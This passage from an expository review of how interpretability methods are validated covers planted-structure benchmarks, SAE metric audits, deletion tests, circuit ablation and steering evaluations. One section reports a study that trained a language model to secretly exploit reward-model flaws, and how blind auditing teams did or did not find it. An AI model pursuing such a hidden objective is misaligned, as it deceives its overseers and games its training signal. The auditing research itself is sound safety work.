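The null comparison should also repeat every step that produced the result, including any search. Suppose a researcher searches 70,000 latents for the one that best identifies negated sentences, and it is right 90% of the time. An average latent from a random network would be a poor comparison because it wasn't selected for its score. The researcher should search an equally large dictionary from each of many random networks and record the best latent's accuracy each time. If these best latents typically reach 88%, the 90% is weak evidence that the model learned anything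 about negation. If none gets above 65%, something the model learned must contribute to the result, but the latent could still be tracking surprise rather than negation.

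## What can models with planted structure show?

Sanity checks remove structure from a network, but researchers can also build a feature or mechanism into the data or the model and check whether a method finds it. For that artificial case, they have the trusted criterion that Cronbach and Meehl lacked, so they can compare the method's results directly with what they built in.

But few people need an explanation of the artificial model itself. A good result on it supports claims about real models only if they are like the artificial one in whatever ways affect the method. In Kane's terms, planted structure makes the scoring step easy to check, but most of the argument still depends on the extrapolation step.

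### Features planted in images and text

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a dataset called BAM by pasting cut-out objects, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten objects appeared in each of ten scenes, for a total of 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. On images without the objects, the first network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, no better than guessing, while the second's stayed at about 95%.

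The dog therefore matters more to the object network than to the scene network, and a good attribution method should give it a higher score in the object network. Scores from GradCAM and concept activation vectors differed most between the networks. Guided backpropagation's maps barely differed, much as they barely changed in the weight-randomisation test.

In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it left a network's output almost unchanged. In over 80% of images, most methods still gave that area much higher scores with the dog than without it. The gradient and GradCAM did better, although the gradient had distinguished the two networks poorly. This test may be unfair to some methods, because some pixels in a patch can raise the output while others lower it, leaving it unchanged overall. A faithful map would show both effects, but Yang and Kim kept only the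 positive scores.

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier dataset in which the background always matched the animal, a dog or a bird. Its makers had assumed that a network would rely on the background. But a network could learn to classify the images well from either the background or the animal alone, so nobody could say which one a correct attribution map should highlight.

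They raised the same objection to a version of BAM in which the dog appeared in only some scene classes. But Yang and Kim had found that when the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. The network therefore did use the dog, though not exclusively.

Zhou and colleagues found a way to force a network to use the planted feature. They keep each image's original label with probability $r$ and otherwise swap it for the other label. Without the planted feature, no classifier can then expect an accuracy above

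$$\max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random, so nothing in the original image predicts them. The researchers then add a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A network that gets 95% of 200 test images right must be using the watermark, because the chance of guessing that well is below $10^{-40}$.

The answer key also has to include places where the absence of a feature can affect the output. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network may classify an image as negative because the top has no watermark. The correct region therefore includes both places.

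Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with one of five changes: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. In networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the changed region. The best method, SHAP, put 69% there on average when the region covered 40% of the image. Most methods did no better on more visible changes, and SHAP found watermarks more easily when they were large, which is a drawback when looking for artefacts that people have missed.

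The 69% needs careful interpretation because the measure adds up absolute scores over the whole image. If the correct region covers a tenth of the pixels and they score 5 while the rest score 1, the map clearly highlights that region, but only 36% of its attribution falls there. Low percentages may therefore partly reflect faint noise over a large area.

The text experiment is harder to explain away. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. The network had probably already passed information about the articles to neighbouring words before it computed attention. If so, the attention weights correctly describe a step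 in the calculation but don't show which words the prediction depends on.

### A feature that helps without being informative

A vet can weigh a restless cat by standing on the scales with it and subtracting their own weight. On its own, the vet's weight gives no information about the cat's, but the vet can't work out the cat's weight without it. Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable.

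Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two features, based on earlier work by Haufe and colleagues. The label is $z$, and $\eta$ is a disturbance unrelated to it:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

The model $f$ is always right. A model using only $x_1$ would make mistakes because of the disturbance, and a model using only $x_2$ would do no better than chance.

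Suppose the vet weighs 70 kg and the cat 4 kg, so $x = (74, 70)$. The gradient is $(1, -1)$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give $(74, -70)$, so the vet's weight gets a score almost as large in magnitude as the reading on the scales. If the features have different units, the suppressor can have the larger coefficient. For example, if $x_2 = \eta/3$, the correct model is $x_1 - 3x_2$.

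Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so $x_2$ should score zero. They worked out the scores that many methods give in a slightly more general version of the example. The gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all gave the suppressor a non-zero score, and so did pixel flipping, which researchers use to grade other methods. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found in experiments that many popular methods did poorly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such methods "suppressor attributors".

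A few methods do give $x_2$ a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, $\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = \mathrm{Cov}(\eta, z) = 0$.

Whether the other methods are wrong depends on what their scores are taken to show. The model uses $x_2$, and changing that number would change its output, so a non-zero score is faithful to the model. The score misleads only readers who take it as a fact about the world. For example, a doctor might look for disease in a highlighted patch of healthy tissue when the network was using the patch to correct for the brightness of the scan. An engineer who relied on Pattern might make the opposite mistake and disconnect the second sensor as unnecessary, which would ruin the predictions.

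So even full knowledge of the data and the model doesn't settle the correct attribution until someone defines "importance".

### Programs built into the weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know in advance which components do what. Steps in the program that work on each token separately become ordinary layers of neurons, and steps that combine information from several tokens become attention heads.

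One of their programs computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it first marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with one dimension for the marks and another for the averages.

We know which layer of this model does the averaging, so we can tell when a method locates it in the wrong one. Probe results are harder to judge. A probe for "this token is x" would succeed on the input embeddings, before the model has computed the marks, because the embeddings already identify each token. Its success would show that the information is present, but not that the probe had found the program's variable.

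Compiled models look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a token, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. The planted program no longer described the compressed model exactly, which the researchers discovered only by comparing it with the original layer by layer.

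In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train an ordinary transformer to follow a given circuit, a set of components with specified jobs and connections. During training, they run the network on one text but give one component the activations it would have had on another. Suppose the network reads "xacx", but the component that marks each "x" gets its activations from a text with no "x". The counting program would then output 0 everywhere, so the training penalises any other answer.

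That alone isn't enough, because components outside the circuit might also contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any change in the output. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the right answer every time on validation data. The resulting weights look much like those of normally trained networks.

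They then tested several methods for finding circuits on 16 of these models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based method, did badly, but a version that uses integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

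Two things may have skewed this ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, perhaps because the models had been trained to perfection, which might explain why some gradient-based methods failed. ACDC may also have had an advantage because it identifies circuits through interventions, which the researchers had also used to define the correct circuit. This would be a form of shared-method bias.

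The planted circuits that serve as the answer key may not be exact. When the researchers replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with average values, there was almost no effect, but replacing them with zeros did have an effect. Zeros may push a network into a state it never normally reaches, or the circuits may be slightly wrong.

### Known features for sparse autoencoders

An answer key for SAEs has to list features and their directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) provided one by training tiny networks to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. Each number is a feature, so the researchers know all the features and can read their directions from the weights. When most of the numbers were usually zero, the networks stored the features in superposition. An SAE trained on the compressed activations should recover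 the features' directions.

Later studies built similar test beds, often with fewer than ten independent features and each with a different design, so their results are hard to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a standard version with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It contains no network. A program generates the activations directly, in four steps:

1. It gives each feature a fixed random direction $d_i$ and pushes the directions slightly apart. On average, a feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour is still about 0.15.
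2. For each sample, it draws one normally distributed number $g_i$ per feature, with some correlation between features. Feature $i$ switches on if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold set by how common the feature should be. The base probabilities range from 40% of samples down to 0.05%.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. A feature stays on only if its parent is on, and two children of the same parent can't be on together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
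4. It gives each active feature a strength $c_i$, usually around 4 or 5 before any scaling by the strength of its parent, and adds everything up:

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

About 34 features are active in a typical sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

Two scores compare an SAE with the answer key. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features so that their directions match as well as possible overall, and then averages the absolute cosine similarities:

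$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. Random directions would score roughly 0.15, so that is a more useful zero point than 0.

The other score, F1, measures how well each latent detects the feature that best matches it. Suppose a latent is active on 100 samples, its feature is present in 80 of these, and the feature occurs in 160 samples in total. The precision is 0.8, the recall is 0.5, and F1 is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62$. An SAE's latents can have good directions but detect their features poorly, or the reverse.

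Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 of any SAE, about 0.88. They have to reconstruct the activations from a small group of latents, then from larger and larger groups. Supervised linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes learned from the correct labels, and the two averages may cover somewhat different features, but the gap shows that the activations contained information the SAEs didn't extract.

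Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what remains unexplained, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features worse. Korznikov and colleagues had also found that SAEs could reconstruct activations well without recovering the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could connect this to a cause because they controlled how much the features overlapped.

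Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that SAEs have problems even when a model stores features as directions. Their result can't show that language models store features this way, so in a language model that hypothesis could be false and the SAEs could also have problems. Their conclusion that the bottleneck lies in the SAEs and how people train them, not in the hypothesis, therefore goes too far.

### An audit of SAE metrics

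Researchers can also use synthetic SAEs to test the metrics they apply to real ones. SAEBench is the standard collection of these metrics, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six of them. Chanin, who contributed to both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, repeated each evaluation on the same SAE with five random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with MCC and F1 on synthetic SAEs.

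| Metric | What it tests | Noise between seeds | Correlation with MCC | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can classify texts, for example by language or profession (5 datasets) | 0.3–1.2% | 0.49 to 0.87 | Rises |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets and more careful tuning | 0.2% | Not tested separately | Rises |
| Automated interpretability | Whether descriptions predict when latents are active | 0.5% | Needs real text | Rises |
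| RAVEL, disentanglement score | Whether editing latents can change one fact and leave others alone | 0.2% | Needs a real model | Rises |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents stops a probe from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession | 3–7% | −0.64 to 0.65 | Falls if many latents are removed, and for some SAEs at every setting |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing latents harms the probe for one class and spares the others | 3–39% | −0.03 to 0.60 | Mostly rises if few latents are removed, falls if many are |

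The noise is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, which favours metrics with high averages. A probe that guesses gets 50%, while TPP scores start near zero, so the same absolute error looks much worse for TPP. Chanin also gives the smallest reliable difference between two single runs, which is 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents and 0.086 for SCR with 500 latents.

The low noise for automated interpretability doesn't contradict the low reliabilities that van der Ben and colleagues found, because they compared the scores of single latents, whereas SAEBench averages the score over 1,000 latents.

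Chanin trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at regular intervals. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. At the standard setting of ten latents, SCR scores still fell for two of the four.

A good metric should usually rise with training, but a falling score could also be correct. Training improves reconstruction, and in matching pursuit SAEs, reconstruction and recovery can move in opposite directions. The synthetic SAEs provide an independent check.

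**Correlation with the known features.** Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three metrics. One probing task, for example, was to detect whether feature 1,347 was active. Chanin also included a perfect SAE, made from the true features and their exact activations.

At the standard setting, SCR correlated with MCC at 0.65, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. TPP had almost no correlation with MCC at its standard setting (−0.03) and a negative one with F1 (−0.69). Its correlation with MCC was higher (0.42) when the task concerned rare features that the SAEs were too small to learn, which suggests that it measures something other than SAE quality. Chanin recommends that researchers no longer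 use either metric.

Sparse probing did much better, but its scores hit a ceiling. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also changed the generator. SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were active more often. In the audit, this counts as another failure of SCR. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and sparse probing's correlations ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 in the same comparison. Chanin attributes the zero to the unusual shape of one curve, which may be right, but five SAEs are too few to justify treating the two metrics so differently. The results from the 35 SAEs and the perfect SAE are stronger evidence against SCR.

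**Telling SAEs apart.** Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in one small design choice. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores. The variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in only seven of them. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On nine scores, including the standard versions of SCR and TPP, a different variant came first for each seed.

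The metrics ranked the four very different SAEs fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but for the four similar SAEs the average was only 0.08. The drop could come from noise, which affects a ranking more when the SAEs are nearly alike, so it doesn't show that the metrics measure different things. Each correlation also involves only four SAEs, and the 0.44 average includes several closely related metrics. Either way, when someone is choosing between two similar designs, the winner may depend mainly on the metric and the seed.

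**The best metric doesn't test decoder directions.** Chanin credits the success of sae-probes to its many datasets and its tuning, but the synthetic test used a simpler form of sparse probing, so it supports the general approach more than these refinements. In a separate check on a real SAE, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent was active on the same texts but had the wrong direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 because it depends only on when latents are active. The automated interpretability score didn't change either. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A researcher who reported only sae-probes could miss that an SAE's directions were useless for editing a model.

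### When does failure in an easy case count?

Most of these researchers accept that success on an artificial model proves little about real ones, but they argue that failure is informative. Yang and Kim expect a method that fails an easy test to fail harder ones too. Lindner and colleagues call compiled models a "minimum bar", and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test.

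Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method that works on real models passes the artificial test 95% of the time, and a method that doesn't work passes 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the method works by 95/60, or about 1.6, while a failure multiplies them by 5/40, or 1/8.

The 60% is high because artificial features are often too clean. SynthSAEBench builds activations by adding up directions, which is also how an SAE reconstructs them. If a real model stores some concepts in another form, such as the days of the week around a circle, an SAE could score perfectly on the benchmark and still misdescribe those concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that the right settings for the generator are unknown because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated.

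The failure rate for good methods is as low as 5% only if the artificial case is easier in every way that matters to the method. If some quirk of the test makes good methods fail 30% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the method is good by 30/40, which is hardly any evidence against it. The very small gradients in InterpBench may be such a quirk. If they are, the poor results of gradient-based methods there are weak evidence of how these methods would do on ordinary networks.

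Failing a test is also weak evidence against a method if the answer key is wrong. A method that found the single-number code in the compressed sorting model would fail a test based on the original program. A map that highlighted the animal might be correct if the network was meant to rely on the background but used the animal instead. With suppressor variables, a method can fail as a guide to the data and still describe the model correctly, because the same key can be right for claims about the data and wrong for claims about the model.

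Researchers can reduce these risks by checking that the model uses what they planted, as Zhou and colleagues did, and by varying the test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, frequencies, strengths and hierarchy of their features. In every version, Matryoshka SAEs generally recovered the features best and matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best. Both patterns resemble results from real language models, where researchers must rely on indirect metrics. A finding that holds across these changes is less likely to depend on one arbitrary setting, although every version is built on the assumption that features are directions.

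### Language models with planted behaviour

A more realistic option is to train a full-sized language model to have a hidden behaviour and then see whether people can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

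The model is much more like the ones people want explained than a compiled sorting program is, but researchers know less about how it works. They know what they trained it to do, but not which directions or components produce the behaviour. This lets them check the claim that the model tries to please its grader, but not that a particular latent represents the grader. The teams could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the interpretability methods contributed.

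Planted behaviour can also be too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after extra training on a narrow subject. The change in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text was enough to reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training data weakened this trace. A method that relies on the trace might pass every test on models with planted behaviour but find nothing in a model that developed the same behaviour gradually during normal training.

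## Can interventions and practical usefulness replace the missing answer key?

Planted structure gives researchers an answer key only for models they have built or altered. For an ordinary model, they can still look for a trusted outcome, or criterion, to compare a method's results against. Psychologists use the term criterion validity for the agreement between a test score and such an outcome, or predictive validity if the outcome comes later, and usually report it as a correlation.

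Two ways of testing interpretability explanations look promising. An explanation that points to a word or a latent often implies that changing that word or latent will change the output, so researchers can make the change and see whether it does. They can also check whether the explanation helps with a task outside the evaluation, such as steering a model towards a chosen subject.

The outcome used to validate a test has to be independent of the test. If the supervisor who rates new employees has seen their test scores, the ratings may agree with the scores for that reason alone. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. In interpretability, the test and the outcome are sometimes the same calculation.

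### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes words from the full text one at a time, beginning with the word that the attribution method ranked highest. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds the words back in the same order. Averaging over all the steps gives versions of comprehensiveness ($\kappa$) and sufficiency ($\sigma$) that grade a whole ranking instead of a single selection of words. For a text $x$ of $L$ words,

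$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-l})\bigr], \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{+l})\bigr]$$

where $x_{-l}$ is the text without its $l$ top-ranked words and $x_{+l}$ contains only those words.

Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a positive score of 0.8, "not" 0.4, "bad" 0.1 and an empty text 0.5.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Outputs during insertion | $\kappa$ | $\sigma$ | $\kappa - \sigma$ |
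|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| "bad" first | 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.33 | −0.10 |

Ranking "not" first scores better on both measures. But the calculation uses the classifier's output for an empty review, and the classifier never saw an empty review in training. Deleting words from longer texts leaves fragments such as "Great film, dull". A large fall in the output may mean that the deleted word mattered, or only that the fragment was strange. Replacing words instead of deleting them makes the texts less strange, but the result then depends on the replacements.

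### Explanations that optimise the metric

A two-word text has only two rankings, so a researcher could calculate $\kappa - \sigma$ for both and report the better one as the explanation. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, applied the same idea to film reviews that averaged 19 words. A text of that length has more than $10^{17}$ rankings, so they used a beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

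The optimised explanations scored 0.720 on $\kappa - \sigma$, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the five standard methods, and 0.006 for random rankings. The search also took slightly less time than LIME. Zhou and Shah asked why anyone who accepts the metric as a measure of quality would use another method.

One possible answer is that the search exploits quirks of the metric. They found little sign of this on four related metrics, where the optimised explanations mostly did about as well as the standard methods or better. (The exception was a metric that expects the output to rise steadily as words return. Random rankings came first on it, and Zhou and Shah concluded that the metric was flawed.)

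They then gave reviews random labels, planted words or sentences that revealed the new labels, and retrained the classifier. When they added a sentence only to reviews labelled positive, the optimised explanations ranked 92% of the planted words at the top, compared with 84% for LIME. When they added a sentence to reviews with either label, the figure was 67% for the optimised explanations and 72% for LIME and occlusion. When the planted clue was a choice between words such as "a" and "the", it was 60% for the optimised explanations and 65% for SHAP.

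Deletion suits the one-sided case because removing the added sentence from a positive review leaves something like an ordinary negative one, so the output should fall. In the two-sided case, deletion leaves a review with no added sentence, which the retrained classifier has never seen. The differences are modest, and the optimised explanations still beat random rankings easily. But the gradient had the worst $\kappa - \sigma$ of the standard methods (0.218) yet found 70% of the planted words in the two-sided case, so a poor score on the metric isn't reliable evidence that a method misses what the model uses.

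### When the definition is also the test

One of the related metrics deletes each word separately and correlates the fall in the output with the word's attribution. Occlusion necessarily scored a perfect 1.000 on this metric, because it defines a word's attribution as exactly that fall. The result would be the same for any classifier, trained or random, so it provides no evidence about this classifier.

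Zhou and Shah generalise the point. A researcher can turn any metric into a method by choosing whichever explanation scores best on it. They can also turn any method into a metric, by scoring explanations on their distance from that method's answer. A developer who is free to choose the metric can therefore make any method rank first.

If a researcher defines importance as the effect of deleting a word, occlusion needs no validation beyond correct code, but its scores support only claims about deletion. A claim that the classifier relies on "never" in ordinary reviews needs other evidence. Planted words can provide it because the attribution method does not use the answer key. For real models, Zhou and Shah recommend testing whether an explanation makes a measurable difference to a practical task.

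### Ablation and context distortion

Researchers test circuits in much the same way. They replace the signals on every connection outside the circuit, then compare the model's output with the intact model's. Zero ablation replaces each signal with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resampling with the signal from a different prompt. The closer the two outputs are, the more faithful the circuit is. A common measure of the difference is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different.

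These replacements also change the circuit's inputs. A component that normally receives a signal from outside the circuit now receives a substitute, and may compute something it would never compute in ordinary use. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and ask whether it gives the wrong circuit a higher faithfulness score than the right one.

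Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four automated search methods on four language-model tasks. The better circuit in each pair was the one that more often gave the intact model's answer on new prompts or, for a task about completing years, more often gave a valid answer. Faithfulness misranked a pair if the worse circuit scored higher. Under resampling, it misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

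These figures are less alarming than they look. When the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness, it was worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, or about one or two of the 100 test prompts. The two measures can also disagree for good reason. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives 0.48 and 0.52, and another gives 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit has a far smaller KL divergence (0.01 against 0.69) but the wrong top answer. Geng and colleagues would rate the second circuit as better, although many people would call the first a better copy of the model.

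The effect of changing the replacement is harder to dismiss. On the year-completion task, Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by swapping components in and out of a published one. Faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of alternatives under resampling but 53.4% under zero ablation, where the higher-scoring circuit was worse by an average of 26 points. The circuits and their behavioural ranking were the same in both cases. However, the behavioural ranking also relied on resampling, because a circuit can't run without some substitute for the missing signals. The jump therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling disagree, and resampling is the standard only by choice. Geng and colleagues add that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

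To test what caused the misrankings, they restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, and the reversals held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring signals at about 5% of the possible locations was enough. The signals outside a circuit clearly affect its score. But the search tried up to 50 random sets of locations for each pair, so it might reverse correct rankings too. Running the same experiment on correctly ranked pairs would show how often that happens.

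### Do interpretability scores predict steering?

Steering is a more practical criterion. To steer with an SAE latent, a researcher adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations while it generates text, or fixes the latent's activation at a high value. If the latent is labelled "baseball", steering should make the model write about baseball.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced the usual way to score this. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean,

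$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1 and zero if any rating is zero. A response that repeats "baseball" and ignores the question therefore gets nothing.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their average steering scores with their automated interpretability scores. Kendall's τ between the two scores was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score would also steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and absent or slightly negative in the two least sparse groups, but each group contained only 15 SAEs.

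Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents can't steer the model, so they selected latents that greatly changed its confidence about the next token when amplified. Steering scores roughly doubled, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.07, and they concluded that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the latents that steer best.

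That conclusion doesn't follow from the −0.07. A percentage gain is easier to achieve from a low starting score, and the more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher. So interpretability could be related to steering scores both before and after selection, but not to the gain. To support their conclusion, Wang and colleagues would need to correlate interpretability with the final steering scores.

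The 0.30 correlation is also across SAEs, so it doesn't show whether more interpretable latents steer better within an SAE. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* found almost no relationship between latents' interpretability and steerability within one vision SAE.

### Finding a latent and changing it

Researchers usually find latents by observation, looking for those whose activations rise and fall with some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that such evidence doesn't in general determine what happens when someone changes the latent. A case from their paper shows why. Two internal values are always equal, and the output depends only on the second:

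$$h = (X, X), \qquad f(h) = h_2$$

A probe on $h_1$ predicts the output perfectly, and its slope implies that raising $h_1$ by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising $h_1$ does not change the output. No amount of data collected without intervening can reveal this, because in such data $h_1$ and the output always change together.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed that probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

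Researchers removed single latents in four language models and tried to predict whether the probability of the answer would rise or fall. Gradients predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes in 17% to 35%. The probes were right less than half the time partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They read only the last token, and many of the latents were active only on earlier ones.

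The gradient's success is almost guaranteed by definition, because a gradient is the effect of a very small intervention. The experiment shows that the approximation still works when a latent is removed completely. It failed for most latents when Guo and colleagues steered at five times the latent's highest observed activation. Even a perfect prediction of the effect would not show that the latent's label is right.

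### The AxBench dispute

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare SAEs with other ways of controlling a model, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, which means training the model further on examples. For detecting concepts in text, the best methods included one that uses the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

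The concepts came from the existing automatic labels of SAE latents, so poor labels may explain the SAEs' poor result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by relabelling latents with tags, such as "baseball", that people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched latents to tags by how well the latent's activity predicted the tag, kept the 50 best matches per forum that passed a rough check of steering ability, and tuned the steering strength for each latent.

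On several forums, the steering scores roughly matched AxBench's result for LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, but prompting still did better. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", is stronger than this result supports. The LoRA score also comes from AxBench's original concepts, and the new ones were probably easier, because prompting scored higher on them too. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the same tags.

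Their evidence about labels is better. SAE steering was rated almost as high as prompting for including the concept when the selected latents had new labels, but not when randomly chosen latents had their old labels. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so part of the improvement came from choosing better latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that the results hardly changed when they stopped checking steering ability and selected latents only by how well their activity matched the tags. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' theorem that observation doesn't determine an effect in general, because observation can still predict the effect in favourable cases. The 50 best matches to popular topics are probably among the most favourable cases, unlike an average latent with an automatic label.

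The two sides are also answering different questions. Both papers found that prompting works better than steering for getting a model to write about a topic such as baseball, but steering can still provide evidence about whether a latent represents that topic.

### What usefulness shows about a label

Suppose a company amplifies a latent labelled "honesty" in its customer-service model and complaints fall. The latent could be making the replies more formal, and customers may complain less about formal replies. The company has good reason to keep using it, but the fall in complaints doesn't support the label. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly objects that tools that answer questions about a model's activations may be useful without giving a mechanistic explanation.

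Steering scores are more specific than complaints because the rater looks for the named concept. But a latent can respond to one thing and promote another. For example, a latent that activates on "the capital of France is" and makes "Paris" more likely would steer well as "Paris", although the label describes its effect and not the text that activates it. Interventions can also succeed with directions that are only partly learned. Korznikov and colleagues found that a constrained SAE matched a fully trained one at causal editing.

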